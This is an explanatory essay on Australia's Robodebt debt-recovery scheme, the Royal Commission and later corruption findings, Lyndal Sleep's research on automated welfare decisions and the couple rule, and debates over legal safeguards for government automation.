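# Lyndal Sleep on the Robodebt Royal Commission and automated government

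## How Robodebt worked and what the Royal Commission found

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme that raised debts against current and former welfare recipients between 2015 and 2019. It used averaged tax records and relied on software for much of the work. Many people who received its demands owed nothing. Commissioner Catherine Holmes delivered the *Report* of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme on 7 July 2023, concluding a public inquiry into how the scheme began and why it lasted. Researchers who draw on the findings include Lyndal Sleep, a social scientist who studies automated decisions in welfare and how they affect the people who depend on it, especially women facing domestic violence.

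Automated decision-making (ADM) is the use of software to make, or help make, decisions about people. In Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making*, a Senate committee traces ADM to rule-based systems older than artificial intelligence, such as a program that calculates a rate of payment from a formula. Robodebt was a simple system of this kind, and its central operation was division. A person who disputes a government decision, automated or not, can seek merits review, in which a tribunal or official reconsiders the decision and may replace it with a better one. Judicial review is narrower, because the court examines only whether the decision was lawful.

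### Fortnightly income and annual data

Social security recipients report what they earned in each fortnight to Centrelink, the government service that pays them. Under the Social Security Act 1991, the payment for a fortnight depends on the recipient's actual income in that fortnight, so someone who earns little or nothing gets help at that time, whatever they earned earlier in the year. The Australian Taxation Office had less detailed records, because employers reported what they had paid a worker over a financial year, or part of one, without dividing the total into fortnights.

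The Department of Human Services (DHS), which ran Centrelink and later became Services Australia, had compared the two records for years. Before Robodebt, a mismatch led to an inquiry. Compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, contacting the recipient and, where necessary, requiring the employer to supply pay details. Under Robodebt, DHS could treat the mismatch itself as a debt. The Commission's overview, which appears in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), sets out the steps. DHS sent the recipient the employer's figure and asked for an explanation online. If the recipient did not reply, could not document a different pattern of earnings, or confirmed that the annual total was right, the system spread the total evenly across the period the employer had named, often the whole year. It then recalculated the benefit for each fortnight,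 and DHS demanded the difference, in many cases with a 10 per cent penalty.

An invented and simplified example shows the error in income averaging. A person earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, loses the job, and spends the next 13 fortnights on benefit with no earnings. The person reports this correctly and receives the right amount. Suppose that benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of fortnightly income above A$150. Income averaging divides the year's A$26,000 by 26 and assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight, including those without work. That is A$850 over the threshold, so the system calculates an overpayment of A$425 for each of the 13 fortnights on benefit. This produces a debt of A$5,525, although the person owes nothing. A 10 per cent penalty would raise the demand to A$6,077.50.

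Averaging is accurate for people whose pay never changes, but many people who move on and off benefits have pay that varies. In 2014, nearly 40 per cent of Australian casual workers did not work the same hours each week, and about 53 per cent had pay that varied between pay periods, according to The Conversation's *Why Robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*. DHS's own analysis that year found that just over 95 per cent of debts calculated by averaging differed from the manually calculated amount. This result appears in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2023), in which the Attorney-General's Department summarises the Commission's report chapter by chapter.

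Recipients had to disprove the figure by accounting for earnings as much as five years old, although the DHS website had told them to keep payslips for only six months and some employers had closed. DHS staff left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would respond online, and letters to former recipients often went to old addresses. In pilots in 2015, about 60 per cent of recipients did not respond. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system, had debts based on averaging.

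Deanna Amato was one such recipient. The Federal Court of Australia's *Statement of Agreed Facts* (2019) records that she earned A$24,811 at a café in 2011–12, began full-time study during that year, and received A$2,882 in Austudy, a student payment, for the period to late June. She had reported her income for the relevant fortnights. In 2017 DHS wrote to an address she had left three years earlier, when she was no longer on benefits and had no duty to update it. A compliance officer telephoned in February 2018, left a message, rang again the next day, and decided to apply the averaged data 53 minutes after the second unanswered call. The debt was A$2,754, nearly everything she had received. According to Victoria Legal Aid's *‘I hope everyone gets the opportunity for justice’* (2019), Amato first learned of it when the government took her tax refund of A$1,709.87. By this stage a human officer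 was carrying out several of the steps, but under written instructions that used the same averaging.

### From the 2014 advice to the settlements

When DHS raised the idea of the scheme in late 2014, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for welfare policy and legislation, advised that debts derived from averaging might not be consistent with the Act. On 20 February 2015, Scott Morrison, then social services minister, signed a minute to ministers that mentioned DSS's view that the law would have to change. Within two weeks, officials had drafted a Cabinet proposal that did not mention averaging and stated that no legislation was necessary. Cabinet approved the measure, and the May 2015 Budget forecast savings of A$1.7 billion over five years from the package that contained it.

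DHS ran a manual version from July 2015 and fully opened the online system in September 2016, moving from a trial with about 1,000 people to 20,000 notices a week. By January 2017 the press was widely reporting wrong debts. The Commission found that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by then, and that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised it at that point. Most of the reviews came afterwards. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) records 220,439 in the first online phase and 928,751 in the two phases that followed.

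Two recipients challenged their debts in the Federal Court in 2019. DHS recalculated the debt of the first, Masterton, using other evidence, hoping to end the case. It also sought advice from the Solicitor-General, who concluded in September that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence of steady fortnightly income. On 19 November the government announced that it would stop raising debts based on averaging alone.

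The Federal Court made the Amato orders on 27 November 2019. According to Mondaq's *Robodebt, a government automated debt recovery system, is unlawful, Federal Court rules*, the orders stated that the demand for payment was "not validly made" and that the notice diverting Amato's tax refund was not lawfully issued. They also described the conclusion that she owed a debt as "irrational, in the requisite legal sense" (Information Age, *Court finds robodebt unlawful*, 2019). The government had conceded days before the hearing, as The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in Federal Court* reported, and both parties agreed to the orders. Amato therefore won without a contested hearing on whether averaging was legal, but the concession left the government with no practical defence of the other debts it had raised in the same way.

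In 2020 the government undertook to refund or cancel all of these debts. It refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and, by the Commission's figures, wrote off A$1.751 billion. Morrison, by then prime minister, apologised that June, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a briefing from the financial regulator APRA. A class action that recipients had begun on 19 November 2019 settled a year later, and group members received about A$112 million in 2022. Their lawyers appealed against that settlement in September 2024, after the Commission had reported. A year later the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million. Michelle Rowland, the Attorney-General who announced the deal, described it in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement* as potentially the largest class action settlement in Australian history. The Federal Court approved it on 23 June 2026. According to Services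 Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, fixed payments are expected between October 2026 and March 2027, and payments to people who chose an individual assessment are expected to start in mid-2028.

Published totals differ, partly because they count different things. The Conversation reports repayments of A$751 million, slightly above the Commission's figure. Reuters' *Australia agrees to record $309m payout to victims of illegal debt recovery* (2025) gives a combined A$2.4 billion for repayment and compensation. That total presumably includes cancelled debts, since the refunds, the 2022 payments and the new compensation add up to only about A$1.33 billion.

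The scheme failed to save the government money. Budgets from 2014–15 to 2021–22 projected savings of A$4.772 billion. The Commission estimated that the scheme actually saved A$406 million and cost A$971 million to build, run and unwind. The government accepted the resulting net loss of A$565 million as correct. The compensation agreed in 2025 is a further cost.

### Unlawfulness

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme heard 115 witnesses and obtained more than 958,000 documents from the government. It found that averaging was unlawful when the average was treated as sufficient proof of what a person had earned. Officers had used averaging legitimately where other evidence, such as a recipient's confirmation of regular pay, showed that the average matched the person's actual earnings. DHS officials had relied on a section of the Act that permits averaging in particular cases, but the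 Commission called their reading a complete misunderstanding.

DHS later defended the practice as a "last resort" for people who had not supplied information. The Commission rejected this too. A person's silence is not evidence of what they earned in a given fortnight five years earlier. The letters also implied that recipients had to respond, but did not invoke any of the statutory powers to require information. The penalty depended on proof that a person had failed to report a change in income, which an average cannot provide. The Commission said only that there was a serious question about whether the tax office had lawfully disclosed the data.

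### Failures of governance

Officials had sound legal advice and kept it from people who could have acted on it. The Commission found that the proposal was likely to mislead Cabinet, and that Kathryn Campbell, then head of DHS, knew this and stayed silent. Campbell had told the inquiry that her silence was an oversight. In the Commission's view, Morrison allowed Cabinet to be misled by failing to ask why the need for legislation had disappeared. The Commission rejected as untrue his testimony that officials had described averaging to him as an established practice.

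The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry in early 2017. DSS withheld its 2014 advice and supplied a new opinion that supported averaging as a last resort. When the Ombudsman's staff pressed for the earlier document, DSS handed it over but falsely claimed that DHS had since changed the process. The Ombudsman's office then examined the scheme's business rules, the written logic that the software applied. In April it reported that the rules accurately captured the legal requirements. Ministers cited that report against critics for the next two years. Holmes blamed the departments for the deception but did not excuse the Ombudsman's office, which had hesitated to use its powers to compel answers. In 2019 DHS persuaded the office to delete a passage on legality from a second report.

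Merits review produced correct decisions but changed the scheme very little. On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor sitting on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, held that averaged data could not prove a debt and directed DHS to use actual salary records. DHS did not appeal or alter the scheme. It treated this and similar rulings as applying only to the individual cases. Because the tribunal did not publish first-level decisions, other recipients had little chance of learning that the argument had succeeded. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's summary includes the Commission's judgment that "individual recourse to review could make no impression" on this systemic failure.

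In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz also warned DSS, in draft advice, that averaging was not permissible. DSS paid the invoice but never had the advice finalised. The privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, conducted three narrow assessments without using its full investigative powers. The Royal Commission considered this approach "too muted" for the circumstances.

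### Departmental culture

The Commission's account suggests that many people held back partly because the public service was under intense pressure to find savings for ministers who had made their wishes plain. Morrison had publicly promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". Staff who thought the proposal immature kept quiet or went unheard, and relations between DHS and DSS were so poor that DHS was reluctant to share its plans. One official abandoned a written brief on the disappointing 2015 pilots before it reached Campbell. The Commission thought the official may have feared delivering bad news. In-house lawyers lost their professional independence, and those at DHS felt unable to question the entrenched belief that averaging was a long-standing lawful practice.

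Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, was among the staff who objected. She raised concerns with supervisors in early 2016 and wrote to Campbell in January 2017, but the Commission found that Campbell failed to engage with her concerns. It acknowledged that the experiences of employees who came forward might not represent those of all staff. Two mothers gave evidence about sons who had died by suicide after becoming caught up in the scheme, and the Commission was confident that there had been other such deaths. In her preface, which Tasmanian Times reprints, Holmes warned that preventing a repeat would depend on the government of the day, "because culture is set from the top down".

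### The recommendations on automation

Holmes treated automation as a key factor in the harm because it removed human involvement at the outset. Automation did not cause the illegality, since DHS staff had already manually raised debts based on averaged income in 2015. The wider problem was that Parliament had authorised automated decisions through piecemeal amendments to many Acts, without common standards for which decisions to automate or how people could challenge them.

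In Recommendation 17.1, the Commission asked the government to consider legislating for a "consistent legal framework in which automation in government services can operate". It said that where agencies use automated decision-making, people affected should have a clear path to review, and departmental websites should disclose the automation and explain in plain language how it works. It also said agencies should make business rules and algorithms available for independent expert scrutiny. The Attorney-General's Department's later consultation paper, *Use of automated decision making by government*, describes the aim of such a framework as ensuring that automated systems are lawful, fair and fit for purpose.

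Recommendation 17.2 is that the government should consider creating a body, or expanding an existing one, with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. The body would examine the technical side of a system and its effects in terms of fairness, avoidance of bias and usability for clients. In both recommendations, the main proposal is something to "consider", which leaves the government considerable discretion over what to enact and when.

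The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme lists 57 recommendations, but the government counts 56 because it excludes the last entry, which has no number. In that entry, Holmes called for the repeal of section 34 of the Freedom of Information Act, which exempts Cabinet documents from release, and for a matching change to the Cabinet Handbook. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet classes the entry as a "closing observation". In November 2023 the government accepted the 56 numbered recommendations, 10.1 to 23.8, in full or in principle, but declined to repeal section 34. Its claim to have accepted every recommendation is therefore true only if the last entry is left out.

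## How Sleep reads the failure, and who reads it differently

Sleep appears not to have published a direct response to the Royal Commission's July 2023 report. The closest is *Reimagining failed automation* (2025), a book chapter she wrote with Joanna Redden that compares Robodebt with an automated system Michigan used to detect benefit fraud. Sleep and Redden argue that such schemes are shaped by the social policy around them, which they describe as neoliberal and driven by austerity. In both places, people faced errors, wrongful presumptions of guilt, and the work and anxiety of clearing their names.

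The Commission also traced Robodebt to pressure for savings, so the two accounts overlap a good deal. Sleep and Redden go further than the Commission on what should replace such schemes. Besides outside critique and rigorous review, they want rights of refusal, a "design justice" approach (roughly, giving the people a system affects a say in its design), and a "politics of care" that starts from what people need. Because both of their cases are failures, the comparison can identify what failed schemes have in common but cannot show that austerity made failure likely. Showing that would require comparing them with schemes that governments built under similar pressure and that worked.

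### Sleep's career and the joint submissions

Sleep trained in science and technology studies, sociology, social work and law, according to *Dr Lyndal Sleep*, her profile at the Australian Research Council Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society (ADM+S). In 2019 she was a research fellow at Griffith University. She later held a fellowship at ADM+S, where she mapped automated systems in social services, and she is now at Central Queensland University and an affiliate of the centre. Her methods are mostly qualitative: interviews, workshops, focus groups, documents and participant observation, often through contacts with advocacy organisations, so she tends to approach a system from the position of the people subject to it.

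Two submissions from ADM+S are relevant to Robodebt, and neither is Sleep's alone. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme dates the first to 1 March 2023, four months before the Commission reported, so the submission cannot be a response to the findings. The Commission credits it to the centre and names no individual. ADM+S's *Mapping ADM Machines in Australia and Asia-Pacific* lists the submission among the outputs of a project on which Sleep worked with Paul Henman and Brooke Ann Coco, which makes her involvement plausible but does not establish it.

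The second is Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and colleagues' *Joint Parliamentary Committee of Public Accounts and Audit Inquiry into Public Sector AI Use* (25 October 2024). Sleep is one of its nine authors. Kimberlee Weatherall led the drafting, and according to the introduction, contributors may not all support every comment or recommendation. The submission discusses the Commission's findings and endorses Recommendation 17.1.

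### Domestic violence and the couple rule

Sleep's best-documented research concerns a different part of social security law. Under the "couple rule" in section 4(3) of the Social Security Act, Centrelink assesses two people's income and assets together if it decides they are a couple. A woman who has left a violent partner, or is trying to leave, can lose her payment if Centrelink still regards her as his partner. If Centrelink later decides she failed to declare the relationship, she may face a debt or prosecution for fraud.

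In *Domestic violence, social security and the couple rule* (2019), Sleep examined how the Administrative Appeals Tribunal applied this rule. She searched a public legal database for couple-rule decisions from 1992 to 2016 that involved domestic violence, and used all 70 she found. She coded each for recurring themes and for circumstances that might make a woman more vulnerable, such as disability or living in a remote area. She then did the same with 19 decisions from New Zealand, which has a similar rule.

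In 59 of the 70 Australian cases, the abuser was the alleged partner. Among those 59, the abuser controlled the woman's housing or living arrangements in 27 and the flow of information in 25. Under the rule, this control could itself count as evidence of a relationship. Decision-makers rarely considered the violence behind it, and the result was often a debt. In 41 of the 59, they also used domestic violence or hospital records, including police reports, which police and hospital staff had collected with the woman's safety in mind. For example, a police report of an assault at a woman's home could help show that she and the perpetrator lived there together, even though some perpetrators go to a former partner's home to harass her.

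Three women in the sample had been to prison for social security fraud under the couple rule. Sleep wrote in an article for the broadcaster SBS that a woman could face a debt before the tribunal and a criminal trial at the same time. New Zealand's Court of Appeal offered a possible alternative in *Ruka v Department of Social Welfare*, when it quashed charges against a woman who had claimed benefits as a single person during a long and violent relationship. Later decisions often referred to the case as a potential ground for exemption. Sleep told The New Daily (2019) that Australia should amend the Act to mention domestic violence explicitly.

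These cases all reached a tribunal, so they cannot show how often Centrelink makes such decisions. Sleep found too few Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander women in the sample and thought they might be reluctant to appeal. Her concern about the rule has some independent support from Margaret Kabare, a researcher at the Brotherhood of St. Laurence, an Australian charity. Kabare reports that the rule causes harm and says that the presumption of a relationship can be hard to disprove.

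None of the 70 cases was about income averaging, but the reasoning is similar. An agency takes a record out of its original context, draws an adverse conclusion, and leaves the recipient to rebut it. In the tribunal cases, the agency infers from a police report that two people live together, while in Robodebt it infers a fortnightly wage from an annual tax figure. The comparison is awkward for anyone who blames Robodebt on automation, because people made the tribunal's decisions with the whole file in front of them.

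### Data records and counter-mapping

In a later paper, *Female dependents, individual customers and promiscuous digital personas*, Sleep (2022) follows the couple rule through three periods: its origin in women-only payments in the 1970s, its rewriting in gender-neutral terms in the 1991 Act, and the digitisation of social security since then. She argues that each period added a way of governing women through their relationships without removing the earlier ones, so a woman may have to deal with Centrelink as a man's dependant, an individual customer and a set of data at the same time. Her argument is historical and theoretical, and she does not measure how far digitisation has changed the outcome of claims.

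A "digital persona" is the picture of a person that an organisation assembles from data. Clarke, Michael and Abbas (2023) use the same term in a case study of Robodebt. In their account, the scheme extended Centrelink's reliance on the persona it keeps for each client. Deanna Amato's persona, for example, showed a steady wage and an out-of-date address.

In a second article, *From Making Automated Decision Making Visible to Mapping the Unknowable Human* (2022), Sleep examines the methods of researchers like herself. Several groups have tried to map the automated systems that governments use. Sleep argues that mapping is a political act, because a map can reinforce the dominant view of a technology and of the future it will bring. She borrows the alternative of "counter-mapping" from critical cartography, the study of how maps serve power. In counter-mapping, people draw their own maps to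 contest the official ones.

An official map of Robodebt might show two databases, a comparison, a recalculation and a letter. A counter-map could begin with the recipient and the obstacles she faced in proving what she had earned. The article describes the method's potential but does not test whether agencies would design better systems if they had such maps. Sleep was also making more conventional maps at the time, as a co-author of the ADM+S survey of Australian social services, so she evidently still saw some use in them.

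### What counts as the system

This work is based on the premise, stated explicitly by the ADM+S project, that automated decision-making is an "assemblage", a working arrangement of data systems and decisions within a social and political setting. On this view, the averaging formula was one part of Robodebt, along with the tax office's annual figures, the savings target, the instructions to compliance officers and the recipients who had to find old payslips. Correcting the formula would have removed the false debts, but recipients would still have had to do much of the agency's checking, under threat of a penalty.

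Weatherall and colleagues reach a related position by considering regulation. They argue that what needs governing "is the government practice, not the particular technology". Their example is the profiling of jobseekers. For years the government used a standard statistical model to estimate a person's risk of long-term unemployment, and they understand that its replacement uses machine learning for the same purpose. Jobseekers cannot see how either model works. Nor would a ban on averaging stop Services Australia from sending debt notices that do not explain the calculation. Weatherall and colleagues point out that the agency sent such notices before Robodebt and still did so in 2024.

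If the system is defined so widely that it includes the Budget, the statute, the software and the staff, saying that it failed is true but not very informative. Someone still has to work out which part, had it been different, would have prevented the harm.

### Automation or government

Anton van den Hengel, who directs the Centre for Augmented Reasoning at the University of Adelaide, thinks the technology was incidental. He told LSJ, a magazine for lawyers, that Robodebt contained no AI and "was just computers". In his view, computers amplify whatever people decide because they make people more productive, and here they automated "the application of a really bad decision". He fears that the scandal has persuaded Australians to keep AI out of government. He thinks Centrelink should automate far more of its work so that staff can go out and find people who need help.

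The history supports him on the central point. The debts that staff raised by hand in 2015 were no more lawful than the automated ones, and a program with the correct fortnightly rule would have applied it just as quickly. Some of the people pursued under the scheme also blamed its makers. Nathan Kearney, a Brisbane musician who says he took five years to recover from his debt notices, says in Context's *Australian Robodebt scandal shows the risk of rule by algorithm* that the worst of it was "the people", not the computer system.

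Weatherall and colleagues at ADM+S agree that Robodebt "did not involve AI", and van den Hengel's forecast about regulation is close to theirs. He expects many laws about the uses of AI and few about AI itself, much as there are many laws about cars and few about internal combustion. The remaining dispute is over whether automating a bad decision changes it in a way that matters.

It probably does, and van den Hengel's idea of amplification helps to explain why. The online system sent as many notices in a week as compliance officers had once reviewed files in a year. An officer who had to obtain pay details from an employer would often have discovered that the work was irregular. Clarke and colleagues distinguish the scheme's automated inference (the assumption that a person had under-reported), automated decision (the conclusion that a debt existed) and automated action (the demand for money).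 An officer with time and authority might have stopped at any of these steps.

This is the basis for the common view that people should be put back into the process. Murray and Cheong (2023), in *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt*, read the Commission's report as showing the danger of replacing human oversight, and recommend a strong ethical culture and systems of accountability. Tapani Rinta-Kahila, who studies public-sector AI at the University of Queensland, told Context that welfare systems need human supervision and a lot of discretion. The discretion matters more than the presence of a person. A compliance officer handled Amato's file, for example, but followed the instructions to average income. Sleep's tribunal cases are a further reason for caution about relying on people, since the members who decided them had wide powers to look at the facts.

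Van den Hengel is less convincing when he says that AI "wouldn't have made that decision". He also says that AI gives the right results when people ask it the right questions, so the outcome still depends on who is asking. An agency that asked a machine-learning system to maximise recovered debt could get something as harmful as averaging and harder to inspect. In *Robodebt*, Don Moynihan, a scholar of public administration, makes the opposite mistake by treating the scheme as a warning against adopting AI widely before anyone has proved that it works. Robodebt is good evidence of what happens when an agency expands an untested process, but because it used division rather than AI, it is evidence about AI only by analogy.

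When the Commission's report appeared, Nataliya Ilyushina, a colleague of Sleep's at ADM+S, observed in RMIT University's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down* that the distance between human and automated decisions raises the question of who is responsible for a failure like this one. An official answer to that question, covering six people, came only in March 2026.

### The 2026 corruption findings

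The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission in a sealed chapter the day before it reported. The agency's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) names them and gives the results of the investigation. Kylie Kilgour, a deputy commissioner, led the investigation because the agency's head had a conflict of interest involving one of the six. Her team drew on the Royal Commission's documents and on interviews and private hearings with more than 40 witnesses.

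Kilgour found serious corrupt conduct by two of them. Mark Withnell, a general manager at DHS, told two DSS officials in 2015 that the new scheme would not involve averaging, although he knew and intended that averaging would be central to it. This partly explains how DSS's legal objection disappeared before the proposal reached Cabinet. Serena Wilson, a senior DSS official, accepted the assurance but later discovered that DHS had not kept to it. In 2017 she intentionally misled the Ombudsman. Kilgour made these findings on the balance of probabilities. She did not refer either person to prosecutors, because key admissions to her investigation are inadmissible in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was too weak.

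Kilgour cleared the other four of corruption: Kathryn Campbell, Scott Morrison, and two officials, Catherine Halbert and Annette Musolino. The Royal Commission had blamed Morrison for not asking why legislation was no longer needed, and she openly disagreed. Robodebt was one of 51 proposals in his portfolio's Budget submission, and ministers worked through that and many other submissions in six weeks. Kilgour thought a minister in this position would rely on the official checklist and the Finance department's briefing. She accepted Morrison's sworn evidence that he never said he wanted to avoid legislation.

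Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, welcomed this as a rejection of key findings against him, including the finding that he had given untrue evidence about averaging as an established practice. The two inquiries disagreed about what a competent minister would have noticed, since Kilgour did not accept that Morrison should have realised the proposal was misleading. Their different conclusions about him therefore can't be fully explained by the different tests they applied, although only the second inquiry had to decide whether anyone was corrupt.

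The inquiries are closer on the rest of the scheme. Kilgour agreed with many of the Royal Commission's criticisms and called the failures "serious maladministration", which the law does not equate with corruption. She attributed Withnell's conduct partly to his branch's "profound ignorance of social security law", an unrealistic timetable and unreasonable pressure from above. She also quoted Justice Murphy, who approved the 2021 class action settlement, as saying that it is wise to prefer a "stuff-up" to a conspiracy as an explanation.

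All this strengthens the case for looking first at what officials did. The software still matters, because Withnell concealed what it was designed to do when a recipient failed to provide other evidence. DSS staff who could read the specification would not have needed to rely on his word. But access alone would not have been enough, since the Ombudsman's office had the business rules in 2017 and still approved them.

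The investigation covered only the conduct of six people in particular events of 2015, 2017 and 2018. Kilgour made no recommendations because, she said, the government had already carried out the Royal Commission's proposals on Budget procedure and on dealing with the Ombudsman. She wrote that the most effective safeguard is to require an independent written legal opinion with any Budget measure of this kind. The quality of that opinion depends on the description the lawyer receives, and the first of the two deceptions she found was a false description.

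In *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026), the independent MP Kate Chaney welcomed the corruption findings and also called for stronger regulation of automated decisions in government. Terry Carney, the former tribunal member who had ruled against averaging in 2017, takes a view closer to Sleep and Redden's. He argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms since Robodebt protect individuals better and may also help with wider harms, though this is untested, but that they do little about the more powerful structural causes.

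## Whether legal rules and rights of review would prevent a repeat

Australian federal Acts have recognised decisions by computer since the 1980s, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman published a guide to good automated decision-making in 2007, eight years before Robodebt began. Neither the Acts nor the guide stopped the scheme. Weatherall and colleagues, the ADM+S group that includes Sleep, conclude that general law and voluntary guidance are too weak. In their October 2024 submission, they endorse Recommendation 17.1 and also call for mandatory rules across the public sector on risk management, testing, transparency, accountability and data governance.

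The rules in force at the time were weak. The Digital Transformation Agency, which sets technology policy for federal agencies, had issued a binding policy on AI, but it required little more than naming responsible officials and publishing a general statement. Agencies did not even have to find out what AI they were using. The standard for the statements covered only AI, not other kinds of automation, so it would not have applied to Robodebt.

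### Notice, explanation and a person who can change the result

Of the legal safeguards, a notice that software was involved would have changed the least for someone who received a Robodebt letter. Carney recounts that by March 2018 any interested Australian could know that some crude form of automation produced the debts. The details of the method stayed hidden, even from Victoria Legal Aid's solicitors and from Peter Hanks, the experienced barrister in the two Federal Court cases. From 10 December 2026, an amendment to the Privacy Act will require privacy policies to disclose the kinds of significant decisions that computers make or help to make. Weatherall and colleagues doubt that such general information will help anyone understand a particular result. A notice in the letter would also not have reached Deanna Amato, because DHS wrote to her old address.

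An explanation of the calculation would have been far more useful. Weatherall and colleagues suggest a right to such an explanation because freedom of information law does not reliably provide one. In a 2022 New South Wales case, an applicant, O'Brien, had asked the state's Department of Communities and Justice how it calculated rental subsidies. Part of the answer was in source code owned by a private company, which ran the calculation on its own servers. Because the department still formally made each decision, the law did not treat the work as contracted out, and the department had no duty to secure immediate access to the company's information.

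DHS could have explained a Robodebt debt in one sentence, by telling the recipient it had assumed they earned the same amount every fortnight. Anyone who had lost a job halfway through the year could then have seen the mistake, and a lawyer could have seen that the Act did not allow it. The recipient would still have had to find old payslips, unless DHS had accepted that it had to prove the debt. More complicated calculations are harder to explain. Carney points out that the government does not even publish figures on how often its jobseeker profiling model is wrong. He would give people a right to the code on request, although most would need expert help to use it.

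The remaining safeguard is access to someone who can correct the result. Australian law mostly lets people challenge a "decision", and Weatherall and colleagues point out that it can be unclear when a decision has occurred if software does the work. Agencies also use software at earlier stages, for example to sort people into categories, before there is anything a court or tribunal will review. According to Carney, DHS deliberately refused or delayed the final decision that Robodebt recipients needed before they could go to the tribunal. Recipients also had to go through two internal reviews, one of which the department imposed without any basis in legislation. A right to deal with a person would have helped only if that person had the authority to set the average aside.

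### A scheme that already broke the law

Robodebt was unlawful from the start, so it is fair to ask what another law would have added. Officials who withheld a legal opinion from the Ombudsman could also have written an uninformative notice.

The Social Security Act set out what DHS had to prove but did not require it to show anyone how it was doing so. A duty to disclose the method would have given the evidence of illegality to people with a reason to use it, years before the Amato case. Officials could have broken that duty too, but people would have noticed a missing explanation much more easily than a missing legal basis.

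A later failure in the same field gives both sides some evidence. The Targeted Compliance Framework is a points system, introduced in 2018, under which the government suspends or cancels the payments of jobseekers who do not meet their obligations. From April 2022 its automated penalties did not match the legislation. Carney discusses the Ombudsman's August 2025 report on the failure, subtitled *When the Law Is Changed but the System Isn't*. By his summary, the employment department's policy staff dominated a weak legal branch, the department did not liaise adequately with Services Australia, and its quality checks failed to catch the problem. The tribunal did not detect it either. The department paused the cancellations only after a long delay, and in December 2025 it promised that public servants would always be involved in decisions to impose penalties.

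The objection is strongest here. Parliament had changed the law but the software did not change, and people lost payments without anyone needing to deceive Cabinet. A new framework could fail in the same way. However, outsiders could not read the software's business rules. If the department had published them, as Recommendation 17.1 proposes, a welfare lawyer could have compared them with the public statute.

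### Harm within the law

The writer Ben Eltham objects that legality is too narrow a test, because Parliament could have legalised averaging. This was a real possibility, since DSS had raised the need for legislation before Cabinet approved the scheme. If Parliament had changed the law, Amato might have lawfully owed the money.

No ordinary statute can fully meet this objection, because a later Act can override it. But requiring legislation still gives some protection, because ministers would have had to defend in public a rule that charged people for income they had not earned in the relevant fortnight. Withnell's false assurance to DSS helped the proposal avoid that debate.

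Yee-Fui Ng, a legal scholar, argues that the court rulings leave room for accurate automation. The Amato orders were based on the lack of evidence for the debt. An agency that used software to check real fortnightly earnings would not have the same problem, even if it employed very few people to do it. The law therefore does not rule out automation, and a lawful system may still treat people badly.

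Aged care is now a case where the complaint is mainly about fairness. Assessors record an older person's circumstances in the Integrated Assessment Tool, and an algorithm uses the answers to set the person's priority and level of funding for care at home. Since November 2025 assessors have been unable to override the result. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reported evidence at a Senate inquiry that the decision to remove that power was made in the lead-up to the 2024–25 Budget.

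On paper, a human delegate still sets the classification under the Aged Care Act, using the information in the tool and the method that the rules prescribe, according to internal notes that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information. Aged care minister Sam Rae has denied that the algorithm replaces assessors, but workers disputed this in HelloCare's *Aged Care Minister claims algorithm doesn't replace assessors* (2026). The legal basis for the ban on overrides is also uncertain. In *Senate Speech*, Scarr (2026) told senators that the ban appeared in a user guide for assessors, but that the rule the guide cited did not mention overrides.

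Requests for review have risen nearly sixfold, Liao reported in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*. Ageing Australia, an industry body, has more than 150 examples of incorrect outcomes, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. Neither figure is an error rate, and a new system might attract more complaints regardless of its accuracy. But the Ombudsman found in October 2026 that the department had administered the system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The concern was that assessors could not change a result even when they judged it clinically inappropriate.

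Political pressure has moved the government further than any legal challenge so far. By early July the Senate had passed a bill to restore the override, despite Labor's opposition, and Rae promised that the government would devise its own form of human oversight (Egan, *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*, 2026). The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027. The change covers only results that are "clearly incorrect", according to independent MP Kate Chaney's statement on her own reform bill, *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026). In late November a Senate committee was still calling for legislation to let assessors override the tool (Yesil, *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul*, 2026).

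This supports Eltham's objection to legality as the only test. It also shows that a framework would have to give someone at the first stage the authority to disagree. The aged care system had human assessors, a human delegate and a route to review, but nobody at the first stage had that authority.

Kate Chaney MP fears a similar problem in the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for disabled people, although the reported ban on overrides concerns aged care. The government is introducing automated tools to determine who is eligible for the NDIS and how much support they receive. Carney finds the stated purpose of new automation clauses in the NDIS legislation promising. The government says the clauses preserve the role of a human delegate and rights of review. They also require a notice telling people when a computer program made the decision. He warns that the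 notice will be useful only if people with very different levels of literacy and English can act on it.

### Correcting one case at a time

Terry Carney objects to relying on review, drawing on his experience as a tribunal member. The tribunal's first level ruled against Robodebt in about 210 cases, and the government appealed none of them. An appeal would have taken the dispute to a second level, where the hearing and the ruling would have been public. Carney also calculates that only one Robodebt debt in 2,000 reached the tribunal.

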